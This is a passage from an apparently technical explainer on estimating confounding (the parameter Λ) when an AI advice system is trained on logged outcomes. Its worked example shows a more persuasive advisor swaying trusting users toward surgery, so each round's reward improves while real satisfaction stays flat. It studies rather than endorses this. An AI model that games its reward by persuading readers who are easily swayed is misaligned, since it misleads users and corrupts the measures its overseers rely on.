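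Suppose the company's value of Λ was right for its old log. The bounds from that log on how many people each treatment would satisfy still hold after the company deploys a new advisor, as long as the same kinds of people use it and the advice affects them only through their choice. But companies usually train in rounds, and the people in the next log will have made their choices after reading the new advice. Hidden factors may affect those choices more strongly than before.

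For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people are trusting and 50 are sceptical, but the log does not record who is which. Trusting people are satisfied 90% of the time and sceptical people 50% of the time, whichever treatment they have. When the old advisor recommends surgery, half of each group has it. The new advisor writes more persuasively, so 90% of the trusting people have surgery, but still only half of the sceptical people do.

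| Advisor | Trusting people who had surgery | Sceptical people who had surgery | Satisfied with surgery | Satisfied with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 25 | 25 | 70% | 70% |
| New | 45 | 25 | 76% | 57% |

Hidden factors did not affect choices in the old log, so Λ = 1 was correct and surgery rightly appeared to make no difference. In the new log, surgery appears better by 19 points. The odds of surgery are 9 to 1 among the trusting people and 7 to 3 overall, so Λ is now about 3.9. If the company still used Λ = 1, the reward would include all 19 points as surgery's benefit. Even with Λ = 1.5, surgery would appear better by at least 5 points.

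Training on the new log would then reward recommendations of surgery, and perhaps also the style that made them persuasive. If the next advisor persuaded even more of the trusting people, the confounding would grow again. The company's apparent results would improve in every round, even though the share of people who were satisfied stayed at 70%.

The shopping experiment shows that training can change people's decisions without changing how they rate the conversation, but it did not measure who was most easily persuaded. No study seems to have measured how Λ changes as an advisor learns. Language model training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which might slow any change in Λ. But the penalty limits how much the probabilities of texts change, and a small change in wording could have a large effect on trusting readers.

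Training could also reduce confounding. If an advisor learned to ask about dry eyes, the log would include that factor, and the remaining hidden factors might matter less. Λ could therefore rise or fall, so the company cannot assume that the old value still applies.

Λ is even harder to track if the advisor remembers its users, because their hidden traits can then affect its advice through their earlier reactions. Jin and Syrgkanis's method excludes such conversations for the same reason.

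The mix of users can change too. If the new advisor became known for recommending surgery, it might attract people who had already decided to have it. The old bounds would still be correct for the old users, but the company would be training an advisor for different people.

One precaution is to keep a small random experiment running through every round of training. Suppose a trial that randomised surgery itself found no average effect. The new log is consistent with that result only if Λ is at least about 1.8, so the company would know that 1.5 was too low, though not that the true figure was 3.9. Randomising only the advice would be easier. If satisfaction was the same whichever treatment the advisor recommended, the company would have reason to doubt the 19-point gap before using it as a reward. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that comparison would be about 4 points.
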